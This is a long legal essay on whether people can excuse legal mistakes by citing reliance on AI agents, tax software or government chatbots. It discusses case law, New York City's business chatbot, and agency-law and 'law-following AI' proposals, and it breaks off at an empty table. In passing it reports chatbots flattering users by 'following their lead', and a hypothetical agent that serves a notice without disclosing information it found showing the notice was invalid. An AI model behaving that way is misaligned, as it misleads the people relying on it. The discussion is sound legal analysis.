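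Switzerland has a very similar statute, but its courts apply it more strictly. Godenzi concludes in *Verbotsirrtum aufgrund anwaltlicher oder gutachterlicher Beratung?* ("Mistake of law on the strength of advice from lawyers or experts?") that legal advice hardly ever protects a defendant there. The Federal Supreme Court denies the excuse to anyone who knew that his conduct might be unlawful. In a 2008 case, two people barred the police from a private event after a lawyer told them by phone that officers without a warrant had no right to enter. The court held that the call could not have removed their doubts. In 2014 a Zurich court went further and treated the fact that a defendant had consulted legal experts as a sign that he had felt uneasy. On that reasoning, if a landlord asks an AI system whether section 21 still applies, his question is evidence against him because it suggests he had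 doubts.

Swiss courts also require that the defendant thought he was doing nothing unlawful at all, so an assurance that he will not be prosecuted, like the one in New Jersey, would not help him. They also excuse only mistakes about complex questions. Godenzi points out that a careful lawyer advising on a complex question will usually mention opposing views, and the doubts these raise defeat the client's excuse. Godenzi would instead ask whether the particular client did his best to choose, brief and check his adviser.

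If the offence required willfulness, as American tax crimes do, the landlord would probably be acquitted, because the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew the law forbade the notice. A chat log containing his question and the wrong answer would be strong evidence that he did not know. But if the log showed that the agent had mentioned the abolition and he had rephrased the question until he got the answer he wanted, it would help the prosecution just as much. The landlord who left everything to the agent has no such log but does not need one, because a person who never thought about section 21 did not know it had been abolished. He would lose only if he strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it, which American courts treat as knowledge.

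### What courts have made of tax software

The closest decided cases are about Americans who blamed a computer program for mistakes on their tax returns. A taxpayer who substantially understates her tax owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, unless she had "reasonable cause" and acted in good faith. Under the regulations, an honest misunderstanding of the law can count as reasonable cause, and the most important factor is usually how much effort she made to get the tax right. These are civil penalties with an excuse written into the statute, so a taxpayer's victory would not create a defence to a crime. But tax software is much more like an AI agent than a law book is, because it collects information through questions, applies the rules and fills in the form.

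Taxpayers who blame tax software for their errors nearly always lose. The Tax Court's usual answer, from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), is that the software is only as good as the information the user enters. In 2010 a Ms Lam compared herself to the Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, who had also made mistakes on his taxes while using TurboTax. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) quotes the court's reply that misusing the software, even by accident, was no defence on the facts. She and her co-petitioner had neither consulted a professional nor looked at the tax authority's website. The court responded similarly in *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), where the taxpayers blamed TurboTax for a first-time homebuyer credit they should not have claimed. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* describes a similar defeat for a man who could not document a deduction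 for past losses.

Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney at a national laboratory, did better in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), where the US Tax Court lifted his penalty of $1,859 because he had made one isolated mistake despite real efforts. In 2007 his wife received interest from a trust, reported on a form that neither of them had seen before, and he bought a more advanced version of his tax software to deal with it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly, but a slip kept the amount off the return, and the program's checking features did not reveal the error. *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* (Marr 2013) argues that the court was wrong to lift the penalty. The decision has no value as precedent, and the software had not misstated any law.

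The Tax Court has at least declined to rule out software failure as an excuse. An auction company blamed software for its failure to report large cash payments, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) argued that a malfunction could never be reasonable cause. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) reports that the court rejected this "blanket assertion" but still gave the company no relief. The company had not shown that its employees entered the information correctly, according to Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures*. A firm that blames an AI agent will face the same demand for proof and will need to have kept the agent's logs.

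Jiaxing Huang's case is much closer to the landlord's, because her software was wrong about the law. In 2015 and 2016 her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money to settle in the United States and buy a house. According to TurboTax, people who receive a gift have nothing to report, "no matter how much or how little". But the recipient of a large gift from abroad must file a Form 3520. Huang learned this in April 2018 and promptly filed the forms, and the IRS charged her about $91,000 for filing late. After an internal appeal she still owed about $36,500, which she paid before suing for a refund without a lawyer.

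In *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California started from the test for relying on a human tax adviser. The adviser must be a competent professional with enough expertise, and the taxpayer must have supplied the necessary and accurate information and actually relied on the advice in good faith. Huang said that TurboTax met this standard. The government replied that she had not claimed to have entered full details of each gift, that she had not asked a professional, and that the same court had rejected a TurboTax excuse in 2018. The judge let her claim proceed. At this stage she only had to present a plausible case, whereas the 2018 ruling came after both sides had produced evidence. He wrote that ignorance of the law would not excuse her by itself, but that it might when combined with her inexperience and the complexity of the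 rules.

He also cited *Olsen* for the idea that relying on software in good faith can support the excuse. That is a generous reading, because the decision was about a typing error. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Penalty Policy for Foreign Gifts Discourages Compliance* notes that it is still undecided whether information from TurboTax can count as advice.

A second case in the same court, *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026), may help settle the point. Jinming Zhang filed her 2017 return with TurboTax and did not know that she had to report $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. The IRS penalized her $71,777, later reduced the penalty by a fifth, and conceded in court that her reasonable-cause claim should go forward. Her background may count against her, since she had studied for a master's in accounting and worked as an auditor. In discussing a 2021 ruling that relying on a computer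 program was not enough by itself, Freeman Law warns that highly educated taxpayers have a harder time showing reasonable cause.

The landlord who asked about section 21 resembles Huang in most respects. He described his situation accurately, got a clear but wrong statement of the law, and acted on it. But he had missed one of the most widely reported legal changes affecting his own line of business, while Huang had missed an obscure form that she, as a private person, had little reason to suspect existed.

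### Leaving the task to the agent

The landlord who let the agent choose the notice cannot claim that anyone advised him. The leading American case on delegation is *United States v. Boyle* (1985), in which an executor left an estate tax return to his lawyer, who filed it about three months late. The Supreme Court accepted that a client can reasonably rely on a lawyer's advice about what the law requires. But it refused to excuse a client who relied on the lawyer to meet a deadline, because finding out a deadline takes "no special training or effort". The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2025 Purple Book* (2024), a set of proposals for Congress, objects that the rule dates from a time when people could simply post their own paper returns.

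Even a taxpayer who hands everything to a professional must review the return. The Tax Adviser (2011) describes a man whose preparer had left some income off his return. The Tax Court said he did not have to redo the preparer's work, but that a reasonable review would have revealed the omission. It said the duty to file accurately "cannot be avoided by placing responsibility on a tax return preparer". A landlord who glanced at the agent's draft would have seen the words "section 21", and searching for them online would have shown that section 21 had been abolished.

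British tax law has a similar rule. A person who misses a tax obligation can plead a reasonable excuse, but relying on someone else counts only if the person took reasonable care. Solicitors Journal's *David Hill v HMRC* reports that two taxpayers failed because they had never queried repeated warnings from the tax authority, HMRC, or asked for clarification when the advice they received changed. The excuse can also cover one failure but not the next. In *Gerrit Wals v The Commissioners For HMRC* (2025), a man had relied on a chartered accountant, and the First-tier Tribunal excused him from only one of his late-filing penalties. If an AI agent sent a series of bad notices, its user could hardly plead reliance on it for those sent after the council's first letter.

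In Britain's best-known tax case involving a chatbot, Felicity Harber appealed against a £3,265 penalty for failing to notify HMRC that she owed capital gains tax. She argued, among other things, that it was reasonable for her not to know the law, and cited nine tribunal decisions that AI had invented. She lost, although Law Gazette reports that the judge accepted she had not known the decisions were invented. AI supplied the arguments for her excuse, which is slightly different from relying on AI as the excuse, and she never claimed that a chatbot had misled her about the tax itself. Cattell, in *AI at the tax tribunal*, treats this and two later cases as warnings about using AI output without checking it.

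### A careful business that misread the law

Some statutes excuse a business that had good procedures, and a deployer that regularly tests its agent might seem to qualify. The US Fair Debt Collection Practices Act protects a debt collector who proves that a violation was unintentional and resulted from a "bona fide error", despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm had told a homeowner that it would assume her debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. She sued, arguing that the Act did not let the firm require a written dispute. Lower courts disagreed about this, and the firm's reading was defensible.

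The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the defence does not cover mistakes about what the Act itself requires. It thought Congress had in mind procedures for catching clerical and factual errors. If a collector's AI agent applied a superseded version of the Act, the collector would be liable however good its updating system was. The Court left open whether the defence covers mistakes about other laws, so a collector whose agent used an outdated state time limit for suing on debts would have a stronger argument.

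The Act also protects collectors who follow the regulator's advisory opinions in good faith, even if the regulator later amends or withdraws them. Like the similar protection in the Securities Exchange Act, this one covers only people who relied on an official source.

### Where AI advice should rank

If relying on a lawyer's advice is no excuse in a legal system, relying on an AI system's advice presumably isn't either. The comparison matters only where a lawyer's advice can excuse, as in Delaware, New Jersey and Germany, and for penalties with a reasonable-cause exception. In those cases, a court could treat an AI system's answer like a lawyer's opinion. It could also treat the AI system as a tool, so that the answer counts as the user's own reading of the statute, which is rarely an excuse.

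American tax practice has mostly treated software as a tool. TaxProf Blog carries a complaint that software does not count as a "professional tax adviser", even though people increasingly depend on it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024) discusses chatbots and tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated advice, because they remain responsible for their returns.

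Relying on a human adviser does not always excuse a mistake either. The blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) reports that the Tax Court accepted one couple's reliance on a large firm specialising in research tax credits. In a 2025 case described in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties*, the court found a claim of professional reliance insufficient. Judges look at the particular adviser and at what the client did, and they could do the same when the adviser is an AI system.

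An obvious objection to excusing people who rely on AI systems is that the systems are not competent enough. The Taxpayer Advocate Service cites a newspaper's informal 2024 test in which chatbots from two leading tax companies gave wrong or irrelevant answers to up to half of 16 complex questions. Models have improved enormously since then, and a current one may well answer more housing law questions correctly than a solicitor who mostly handles divorces. But general ability is the wrong measure for a landlord asking about a recent reform, because Prior and colleagues found that capable models confidently stated rules that had changed after their training. A court should therefore ask whether the system was competent to state the law as it stood on the day it was asked, which depends heavily on whether it could look things up.

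The system's independence is a bigger problem. Busch treats an adviser's financial interest in the client's plan as a warning sign, and exposure to civil or criminal liability as one indication of objectivity. The letting platform makes money by handling landlords' paperwork, so it has some interest in the notice going out. A solicitor who gives bad advice risks a negligence claim and a disciplinary hearing, whereas many AI companies try to exclude liability in their terms of use. Chatbots also tend to go along with the user. Warner told Straight Arrow that a chatbot "follows your lead", so a client who frames the question badly gets a bad answer. This raises the old worry about defendants shopping for a compliant lawyer, and rewording a question is easier than finding another lawyer.

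AI users can more easily prove which facts they disclosed than a client who phoned a lawyer, because a chat log preserves every word. But they may not have disclosed enough. A good lawyer asks about facts the client does not know are relevant, while an AI system may just answer the question. This is unlikely to be a problem for the landlord, because the only fact that mattered was the date.

Companies often attach a disclaimer asking users to verify the system's output. In a Swiss court, that alone might defeat the excuse, since a user who has read it knows that the answer could be wrong. This seems too harsh, because a warning that appears under every answer doesn't show users which answers to distrust, and most people soon stop reading it. A specific warning should count more against the user. If the agent had added that its training data ended in mid-2025 and that a bill to abolish section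 21 was then before Parliament, any sensible landlord would have checked before sending the notice.

A visible cutoff date also weakens the user's excuse. Like someone reading a 2019 housing law handbook, he knows that he needs to check for later changes. This gives companies a reason to hide the cutoff, since their customers then have a better excuse. Courts could reduce that incentive by counting a hidden cutoff against the company when a customer sues it to recover his loss.

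What the user asked the agent to do should probably matter most. The landlord who typed "is this still the law today? check the official source" did roughly what Olsen did when he bought better software and ran its checks. If the agent replied that it had checked and found section 21 in force, he has a better excuse than someone who read an old statute without checking whether it still applied. He has a weaker excuse than a client whose solicitor told him the same thing, because the solicitor owed the client a professional duty to get it right. Reliance on AI advice therefore belongs somewhere between reliance on a lawyer's opinion and reliance on the user's own reading, and how far it excuses depends mostly on the steps the user took.

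Gray Reed also asks whether a client can still plead reliance on an accountant who used AI. He probably can if he didn't know about the AI, since he chose a qualified person and trusted that person's judgment. Reliance would be harder to plead if he knew the accountant was passing on a chatbot's answers without reading them.

### Whether easy checking makes ignorance harder to excuse

AI systems could revive the old argument that anybody can find out the law, at least for simple questions, because anyone with a phone can now ask whether a rule is still in force and get an answer in seconds. If checking takes almost no effort, a person who did not check has little excuse. New Jersey's "all means available" would include a free AI search, and the remark in *Boyle* about deadlines would apply to many other points of law.

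The reply is that lay users cannot tell a current answer from an outdated one, because both are written in the same confident prose. Asking again does not help if the second answer comes from the same old training data, and the people who most need to check are those who have no idea that anything has changed. Huang had in a sense already checked, since her software covered the question and told her that she had nothing to report. Cheap AI answers may even leave people worse informed if they replace a visit to a lawyer. In *AI as a Legal Advisor*, Evans (2026) writes that a university law clinic has seen a significant drop in enquiries, and connects this with the growing use of AI. Evans, a law student, also points to the legal aid cuts of 2012, which by her account reduced the share of people eligible for civil legal aid from four in five to one in four. It would be hard to tell people who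 lost their eligibility that they have no excuse for getting the law wrong because they can ask an AI.

This reply is persuasive for a private person with an obscure problem. It is much weaker for the landlord, and weaker still for the platform. Both were in a regulated business and could have read the government's guide for free, and neither needed legal skill to understand that section 21 had been abolished. When the law is easy to look up, the standard should rise most for people who act repeatedly in the same field, because they know which rules they depend on and can check them on a schedule.

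## Outdated answers from government chatbots

A person who relied on the official responsible for a law has a much better excuse than one who relied on a lawyer or a commercial AI system. Public bodies now answer legal questions through chatbots, and some answers are outdated. Someone who follows one of these can argue that the state itself misled him. His chances depend on whose statement the answer was, and on whether he is contesting a punishment or claiming money.

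### What researchers found in official chatbots

The American law professors Blank and Osofsky did much of the research on these systems. In *Automated Agencies*, they surveyed the tools of all US federal agencies for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to government procedure. They compared two of the most developed tools with the underlying law, and in autumn 2021 they held ten interviews with officials who were responsible for such tools or supported their development.

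One of the two tools was Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, which matches a typed question to a topic and returns a prepared answer with links. By 2020 it had handled more than 35 million inquiries. The other was the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which takes the taxpayer through a fixed series of questions and then displays an answer. Agency staff had approved all the answers in advance.

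Most of the errors came from oversimplifying the law. A permanent resident who asked Emma whether she could leave the United States for eight months to care for a sick relative would be told that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship, and the resident would learn this only by following a link that did not look important. The tax tool treated a car salesman's MBA fees as deductible, although the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results. It also treated a swimmer's athletic scholarship as taxable without asking about the scholarship's terms, which determine whether it is taxable under a 1977 IRS ruling.

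None of these answers was out of date. When the government moved the 2020 tax deadline to 15 July because of the pandemic, the tax tool gave the new date.

The evidence of outdated answers in federal tools is thinner. Blank and Osofsky could not always tell who was responsible for tracking changes in the law. One official found updates easier when there was "an active change" and harder when guidance gradually went out of date. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025), an account of a talk by Osofsky, reports that typically only two or three people build and maintain a tool, and that they do not always hear about legal changes. Users therefore sometimes get outdated law, though the account gives no estimate of how often. Users would struggle to notice, because the tools Blank and Osofsky studied gave no effective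 dates and no agency published an archive of old answers.

State chatbots have similar problems. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, put three questions to 25 state chatbots that handle unemployment benefits. When they asked New Jersey's chatbot which documents a claimant needs, it replied that federal pandemic benefits had ended "as of Sept. 4", meaning September 2021. This was true, but someone who had just lost a job could easily conclude that there were no benefits left to claim. Most of the other failures were not obviously connected to outdated law. Only 14 chatbots gave useful help on how to file a claim, 8 on which documents were needed, and 6 on whether a person who quit for health reasons was eligible. The five that seemed to use generative AI did much better than the rest.

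Some of the federal officials doubted that users relied on the tools. One argued that the tool only repeated general information from the website, and that people relied on the agency only when they took a further step such as filing a form. Another insisted that none of the content "could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved it. All agreed that users had no legal right to rely on the tools.

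This is hard to reconcile with how heavily agencies promote these tools. In 2021 IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received, and a taxpayer who cannot get through will probably act on what he reads on the website. But Blank and Osofsky did not interview users, so their study cannot show how many people followed a wrong answer.

### Dates, archives and relief from penalties

Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies put an effective date on every answer, point out law that is unsettled or has recently changed, publish an archive explaining each change to an answer, and let users download a record of the exchange. A taxpayer audited two years later could use that record to prove what answer he had received.

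They also propose that agencies be bound by answers that are the same for every user, but only if those answers do not conflict with the law. This would not help a person who received an outdated answer, because that answer conflicts with current law. Their proposal on penalties would help him. Anyone who reasonably relied on an automated answer could use it as a defence against penalties, even if the answer depended on facts he had entered, though he would still owe the tax.

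ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) adopted most of the ideas about dates and records. It advises agencies to update their tools promptly, show when each was last updated, keep a searchable public archive of changes, and give users a record with the date and time. It also advises them to be open about unsettled law, but has no separate recommendation on flagging recent changes. A "last updated" date for a tool is less useful than an effective date for each answer, because an agency may have updated one topic yesterday and left a two-year-old answer on another.

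ACUS was more cautious about penalties, asking agencies only to "consider" whether good-faith reliance should be a defence, and to announce their position prominently. Agencies do not have to follow its recommendations, but UNC School of Law reports that some have since improved their disclaimers and records.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a generative AI chatbot for business owners. The city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines. The chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information".

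*Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of an investigation by the non-profit news organisation The Markup, describes how its reporters tested the chatbot in March 2024 with questions a landlord or restaurant owner might ask. Ten staff members asked whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, which help poorer tenants pay their rent. All ten got the answer no, which was wrong, although one reporter had earlier got the right answer. When Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, ran her own test, the chatbot stated that a landlord could lock out a tenant.

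A few days later, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* (Allen, 2024) reported the clearest outdated answer: the chatbot still gave the city's minimum wage as $15 an hour, about three months after it had risen to $16.

| Chatbot's answer | Law in spring 2024 | Outdated or simply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage is $15 | $16 since the start of 2024 | Outdated, since $15 was correct when the chatbot was launched |
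| A restaurant can refuse cash | Illegal under a 2020 city law | Possibly outdated |
| No rules cover notice of schedule changes | Rules applied to some employers | Possibly outdated |
| Landlords can refuse housing vouchers | Illegal, except in some small buildings | Simply wrong |
| Employers can take workers' tips | Illegal | Simply wrong |
| A landlord can lock out a tenant | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days | Simply wrong |

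The cash law was more than three years old when the chatbot launched, so the model's knowledge cutoff probably does not explain that error. The model may have relied on an older text or just produced a plausible answer. Even the wage figure could have come from an outdated city web page. Neither Microsoft, which supplied the underlying AI service, nor City Hall would tell Reuters what caused the mistakes.

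Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online, and the city added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) notes that when reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) found that the chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent information. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said that cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February. Nobody knows whether any business broke the law because of the chatbot's answers.

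### Whether a generated answer is an official statement

Suppose a Brooklyn landlord asked the chatbot in January 2024 whether he could change the locks on a tenant of two years. It said yes, so he changed them, which is a crime in New York City. The answer was wrong rather than outdated, but an outdated answer would raise mostly the same issues, because the defence depends mainly on who made the statement and whether it was reasonable to trust it.

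New York excuses someone who relied on an interpretation "officially made or issued" by the public servant or body responsible for the law. A prosecutor would object that nobody in government had made the chatbot's interpretation. The objection would be weak against a user of Emma, because officials had approved Emma's wording. It would be stronger against the landlord, because no official had seen the chatbot's answer before he did.

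The landlord could reply that the city chose to publish whatever the model produced, on its own site and under its own name, and that he could not tell an approved answer from a generated one. This argument should carry weight under the constitutional defence, which rests on the unfairness of the state punishing someone it has misled. Whether it satisfies the wording of the New York statute is less clear, and courts appear not to have decided the point.

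He also has to show that the statement came from the right office. The chatbot used material from the Department of Small Business Services, which is not responsible for enforcing eviction law. He could argue that the city as a whole is the responsible body, which is plausible for laws the city made and enforces, such as the one on cash. But the one clearly outdated answer was about the minimum wage, which state law sets and the state's labor department enforces, so the city was not responsible for interpreting that law.

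Other general-purpose government chatbots will raise the same difficulty, because they answer questions about laws that many offices enforce. Canadian courts may be more forgiving, since they ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have considered the source responsible for advice on that law. A city page offering "official" information on compliance could well meet that test.

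The statement must also have told him that his conduct was legal. The lockout answer did, but an answer like Emma's, which was accurate but left out a serious consequence, would probably not be enough.

He could have difficulty proving what the chatbot told him. The city's policy was to delete most data within 30 days, and asking the chatbot again would prove little because its answers varied. He would need a dated screenshot or a time-stamped record like those ACUS recommends.

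Finally, his reliance must have been reasonable. In January the page had only a small note that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect content. By April it had a warning not to treat the answers as legal advice, so a landlord who asked in May would almost certainly lose. Even if he had asked in January, a court might think any landlord should know he can't evict a tenant without going to court.

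An employer who asked about the minimum wage that month would look more reasonable, because the $15 figure had been right a few weeks earlier and many other web pages would still have listed it. But employers are expected to know that wage rates change, often at the start of a year.

### When the user wants money or benefits

The employer's staff could still claim the missing dollar an hour even if the employer had a good excuse, because an excuse protects only against punishment. People who want money from the government usually have to argue estoppel instead. This rule stops someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on, but it rarely works against the US government.

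In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a home-care provider asked the insurer that handled its Medicare claims whether it could claim for salaries already covered by a federal grant. The insurer repeatedly and wrongly said yes, and the government later demanded about $71,000 back. The Supreme Court ruled for the government because the provider had lost only money it was never entitled to and should have known that the insurer could not settle questions of policy.

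The Court also gave weight to the advice being oral. It explained that putting advice in writing makes the author think about it and allows others to review it. A chatbot's answer is in writing, but if a model generated it on the spot, no official thought about it or had a chance to review it, so on this reasoning it is closer to oral advice than to a letter.

Charles Richmond's case, *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), closely resembles one about an outdated chatbot. Richmond was a former Navy welder with a disability pension, which he would lose if he earned too much from other work. Until 1982, he would have lost it only after exceeding the earnings limit two years in a row, but Congress then reduced this to one year. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much overtime he could work. The staff described the old two-year rule and gave him an official form that also stated it. The form had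 been correct when the government wrote it in 1981. Richmond worked the overtime and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond by seven votes to two. Under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury, and it had not authorised this one. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but it noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel it had reviewed. An official form from government staff did not help Richmond, so an answer from a federal chatbot would not help someone claiming the same kind of payment. Some state courts are more willing to hold their governments to official advice.

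The reasoning in *Richmond* is a poor argument against Blank and Osofsky's proposal on tax penalties, because a taxpayer who asks the IRS to drop a penalty is not asking for a payment that Congress never authorised. But taxpayers who relied on the tax tool have limited protection under current rules. One defence to a negligence penalty requires a "reasonable basis" in a listed legal source, and the tool is not on the list. A separate rule protects people who received wrong written advice from the IRS, but the tool displays a notice limiting the use of its answers under that rule.

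People who never apply for a benefit because a chatbot wrongly told them they do not qualify are in a worse position still. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A rejected applicant can normally appeal, but someone who never applied has no decision to appeal against. Due process rules on benefit decisions offer little help for the same reason, and estoppel is unlikely to get them the money.

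The remaining option is a disclaimer, which in practice makes the user bear the consequences of the chatbot's error. Companies do much the same through their terms of use, but their customers can often go elsewhere, while people who need Medicaid have to deal with the government.

### The case for disclaimers

Agencies have good reasons not to want to be bound by their chatbots. If a wrong answer could bind the government, a programming mistake could in effect change a law Congress passed. In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court also worried that agencies would respond to liability by giving the public less information. Some users might cheat, for example by falsely telling the tax tool that they had bought business equipment. Partly for this last reason, Blank and Osofsky would not bind agencies to answers that depend on what the user enters.

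Agencies also have a practical reason to give short answers with a warning attached. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that users do not read long answers, and a tool that listed every exception might help fewer people. A brief disclaimer lets an agency keep a tool that is usually right without guaranteeing every answer.

These arguments are stronger against paying people benefits they are not entitled to than against sparing them a penalty. A court or agency can excuse a user who was honest and careful while refusing to excuse one who lied to the tool or ignored an obvious warning.

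Some disclaimers mention outdated information. South Dakota's unemployment chatbot opens each chat with a warning that its training information may not be up to date. A note under the wage figure showing that it dated from October 2023 would have helped the New York employer more, because it would have given her a reason to check for a new rate in January.

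## Whose mistake counts when an AI agent acts

When Jiaxing Huang trusted her tax software, a court could ask what she had believed and whether she had good reason to believe it. When an AI agent chooses and sends an eviction notice, a court has less to examine, because the landlord may never have thought about section 21. The outdated rule is in the model's parameters, and nobody can prosecute or sue a model because it is not a legal person. A defence of mistake requires a defendant who was mistaken, so someone has to decide whether the software's error counts as a human's mistake and, if so, whose.

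### What passes from an agent to a principal

Most writers on the subject start from agency law, which governs cases where one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). If a landlord hires a human letting agent, any notice the agent serves within his authority counts as the landlord's own. An agent's authority extends beyond express instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells him only to get an urgent document to another city by nine the next morning. If the assistant picks the most expensive of three couriers, the boss has to pay, because the assistant could reasonably believe he had permission.

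Software cannot be an agent in this legal sense because an agent must consent to the relationship, and Desai and Riedl use agency law only as a guide to what can go wrong. This hardly matters when deciding whose act something is. American statutes on electronic contracts can bind a business to deals its software makes even if no human looked at them. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, explain that the decision to deploy the software counts as the necessary intention. By the same reasoning, the June notice is the landlord's, whether a clerk or a program sent it.

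Civil courts also generally treat a principal as knowing what his agent knows, provided that it matters for the agent's work. If a human letting agent has read about the abolition of section 21, it does not help the landlord that he had not. American courts do the same with companies in criminal trials, either attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or adding together what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the judge let the jury find that the bank knew its reporting duty even if each employee knew only part of it. An individual landlord, however, does not usually become guilty of an offence that requires knowledge just because somebody working for him had that knowledge.

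An agent's ignorance does not pass to the principal in this way. The rule about knowledge exists so that nobody can benefit by having an agent know things for him. A matching rule for ignorance would defeat that purpose, since anyone who wanted an excuse could hire an agent who knew nothing. A landlord who has read about the abolition also does not stop knowing about it when he hires someone who has not. The principal can therefore plead only his own state of mind. To use an excuse that depends on a belief, such as the Model Penal Code's, he must have held the belief himself.

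English judges have also refused to find a guilty mind by combining what two innocent people knew and did. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent honestly praised a bungalow without knowing it had serious defects. The owner knew about the defects but did not know what the agent had said. The Court of Appeal held that neither had committed fraud, though the answer would have been different if the owner had deliberately kept the defects from the agent.

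It can be unclear who an AI agent's principal is. OpenAI's published rules for its models, in the February 2025 version that Desai and Riedl discuss, rank a user's instructions below those of the companies that provide and build the service. Desai and Riedl conclude that an agent designed this way would legally work for the deployer. The software would then act for the platform, which would act for the landlord.

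### Four versions of the June notice

The actual penalty for the June notice applies regardless of what anyone knew. To see when knowledge would matter, suppose Parliament had punished only people who knew that such a notice was worthless or were reckless about whether it was, much as it did for landlords who rely on a section 8 ground that will fail.

Suppose the agent applies the old rule and the landlord has heard nothing about the new one. The landlord is not guilty of the knowing offence, because he himself did not know about the new rule. The agent's ignorance makes no difference. He could still be reckless if he suspected that the agent was out of date and let it go ahead. A landlord who paid no attention is therefore harder to convict than one who worried a little. This result is uncomfortable, but it is the same when the adviser is human.

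**Agent wrong, landlord aware of the new law.** If the landlord saw the draft and did nothing to stop it, he is guilty, however old the model's training data is. If he never saw it, he was wrong only about what his agent was doing, which is a mistake of fact and could well excuse him. It would not excuse a landlord who deliberately chose an out-of-date agent so that he could blame it. Criminal law treats a person who commits an offence through a child as the real offender, and Gervais and Nay accept that the same may apply to someone who uses a simple AI system as his instrument.

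**The landlord overrules a correct warning.** The agent warns that section 21 has been abolished, but the landlord tells it to send the notice anyway. If he sincerely thought the warning was wrong, then strictly speaking he did not know the law, just as John Cheek did not. Few juries would believe him with the warning in the log, and ignoring it was probably reckless even if they did. The case is harder if the agent fetches a page about the abolition but serves the notice without mentioning it. If a human agent had read the page, a civil court would treat the landlord as knowing what it said. If software fetched it, the court might instead treat the page like an unread paper in the landlord's own files.

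**If the agent is wrong and the platform knew about the cutoff but didn't tell an unaware landlord**, the platform is in serious legal trouble. Someone on its staff almost certainly knew that section 21 had ended, and someone else knew how old the model was. An American court could combine what they knew and attribute it to the company. English courts are more reluctant, because they have traditionally looked for the guilty mind among a company's most senior people. Recklessness would be easier to prove than knowledge in either country, since the company knew of the gap in the model's knowledge and kept sending notices. In a civil case, a court might attribute the platform's knowledge to the landlord because the platform acts for him, even though it told him nothing. He would then have to recover his loss from the platform.

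### Judging the people by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging what an AI agent does without asking whether anyone held a mistaken belief. They would use two methods the law already has: ascribing an intention to someone regardless of what he actually thought, and measuring his conduct against that of a reasonable person. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design, maintain and deploy it would have to act reasonably, even where the law would require proof of knowledge or recklessness if a human had done the same thing. Ayres and Balkin's guiding idea is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

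They argue that the law considers what people were thinking mainly to protect their liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how threatening they were, because convicting people without such proof would make others afraid to speak. Software has no liberty to protect, and fear of prosecution cannot silence it.

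For a mistake of law, this makes sincerity irrelevant. The test becomes whether a reasonable business would let an agent send legal notices based on year-old knowledge, and for section 21 in June 2026 it surely would not. The proposal would also remove Cheek's defence whenever the error came from software, leaving a taxpayer whose agent applied last year's rules worse off than one who made the same mistake himself. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from liberty, because the taxpayer is the one who would go to prison. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal for defamation and copyright, where the usual stake is money and the proposal is much easier to accept.

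They also say that users who publish a model's output should take reasonable steps to verify it. They expect that some systems will one day be reliable enough to trust without checking. Current models are not yet that reliable on rules that changed after their training.

### Whether software can know the law

A more radical answer is to put the duty on the software. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. They compare an agent to a knife that could sense an imminent murder and retract its blade, which it would seem reasonable to require. Developers and users would still have to make sure that their agents obey the law.

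Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, so the proposal needs a way to determine what an agent knew. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several without choosing among them. These lead to different conclusions about the June notice.

| Basis for deciding what the agent knew | Result for the June notice |
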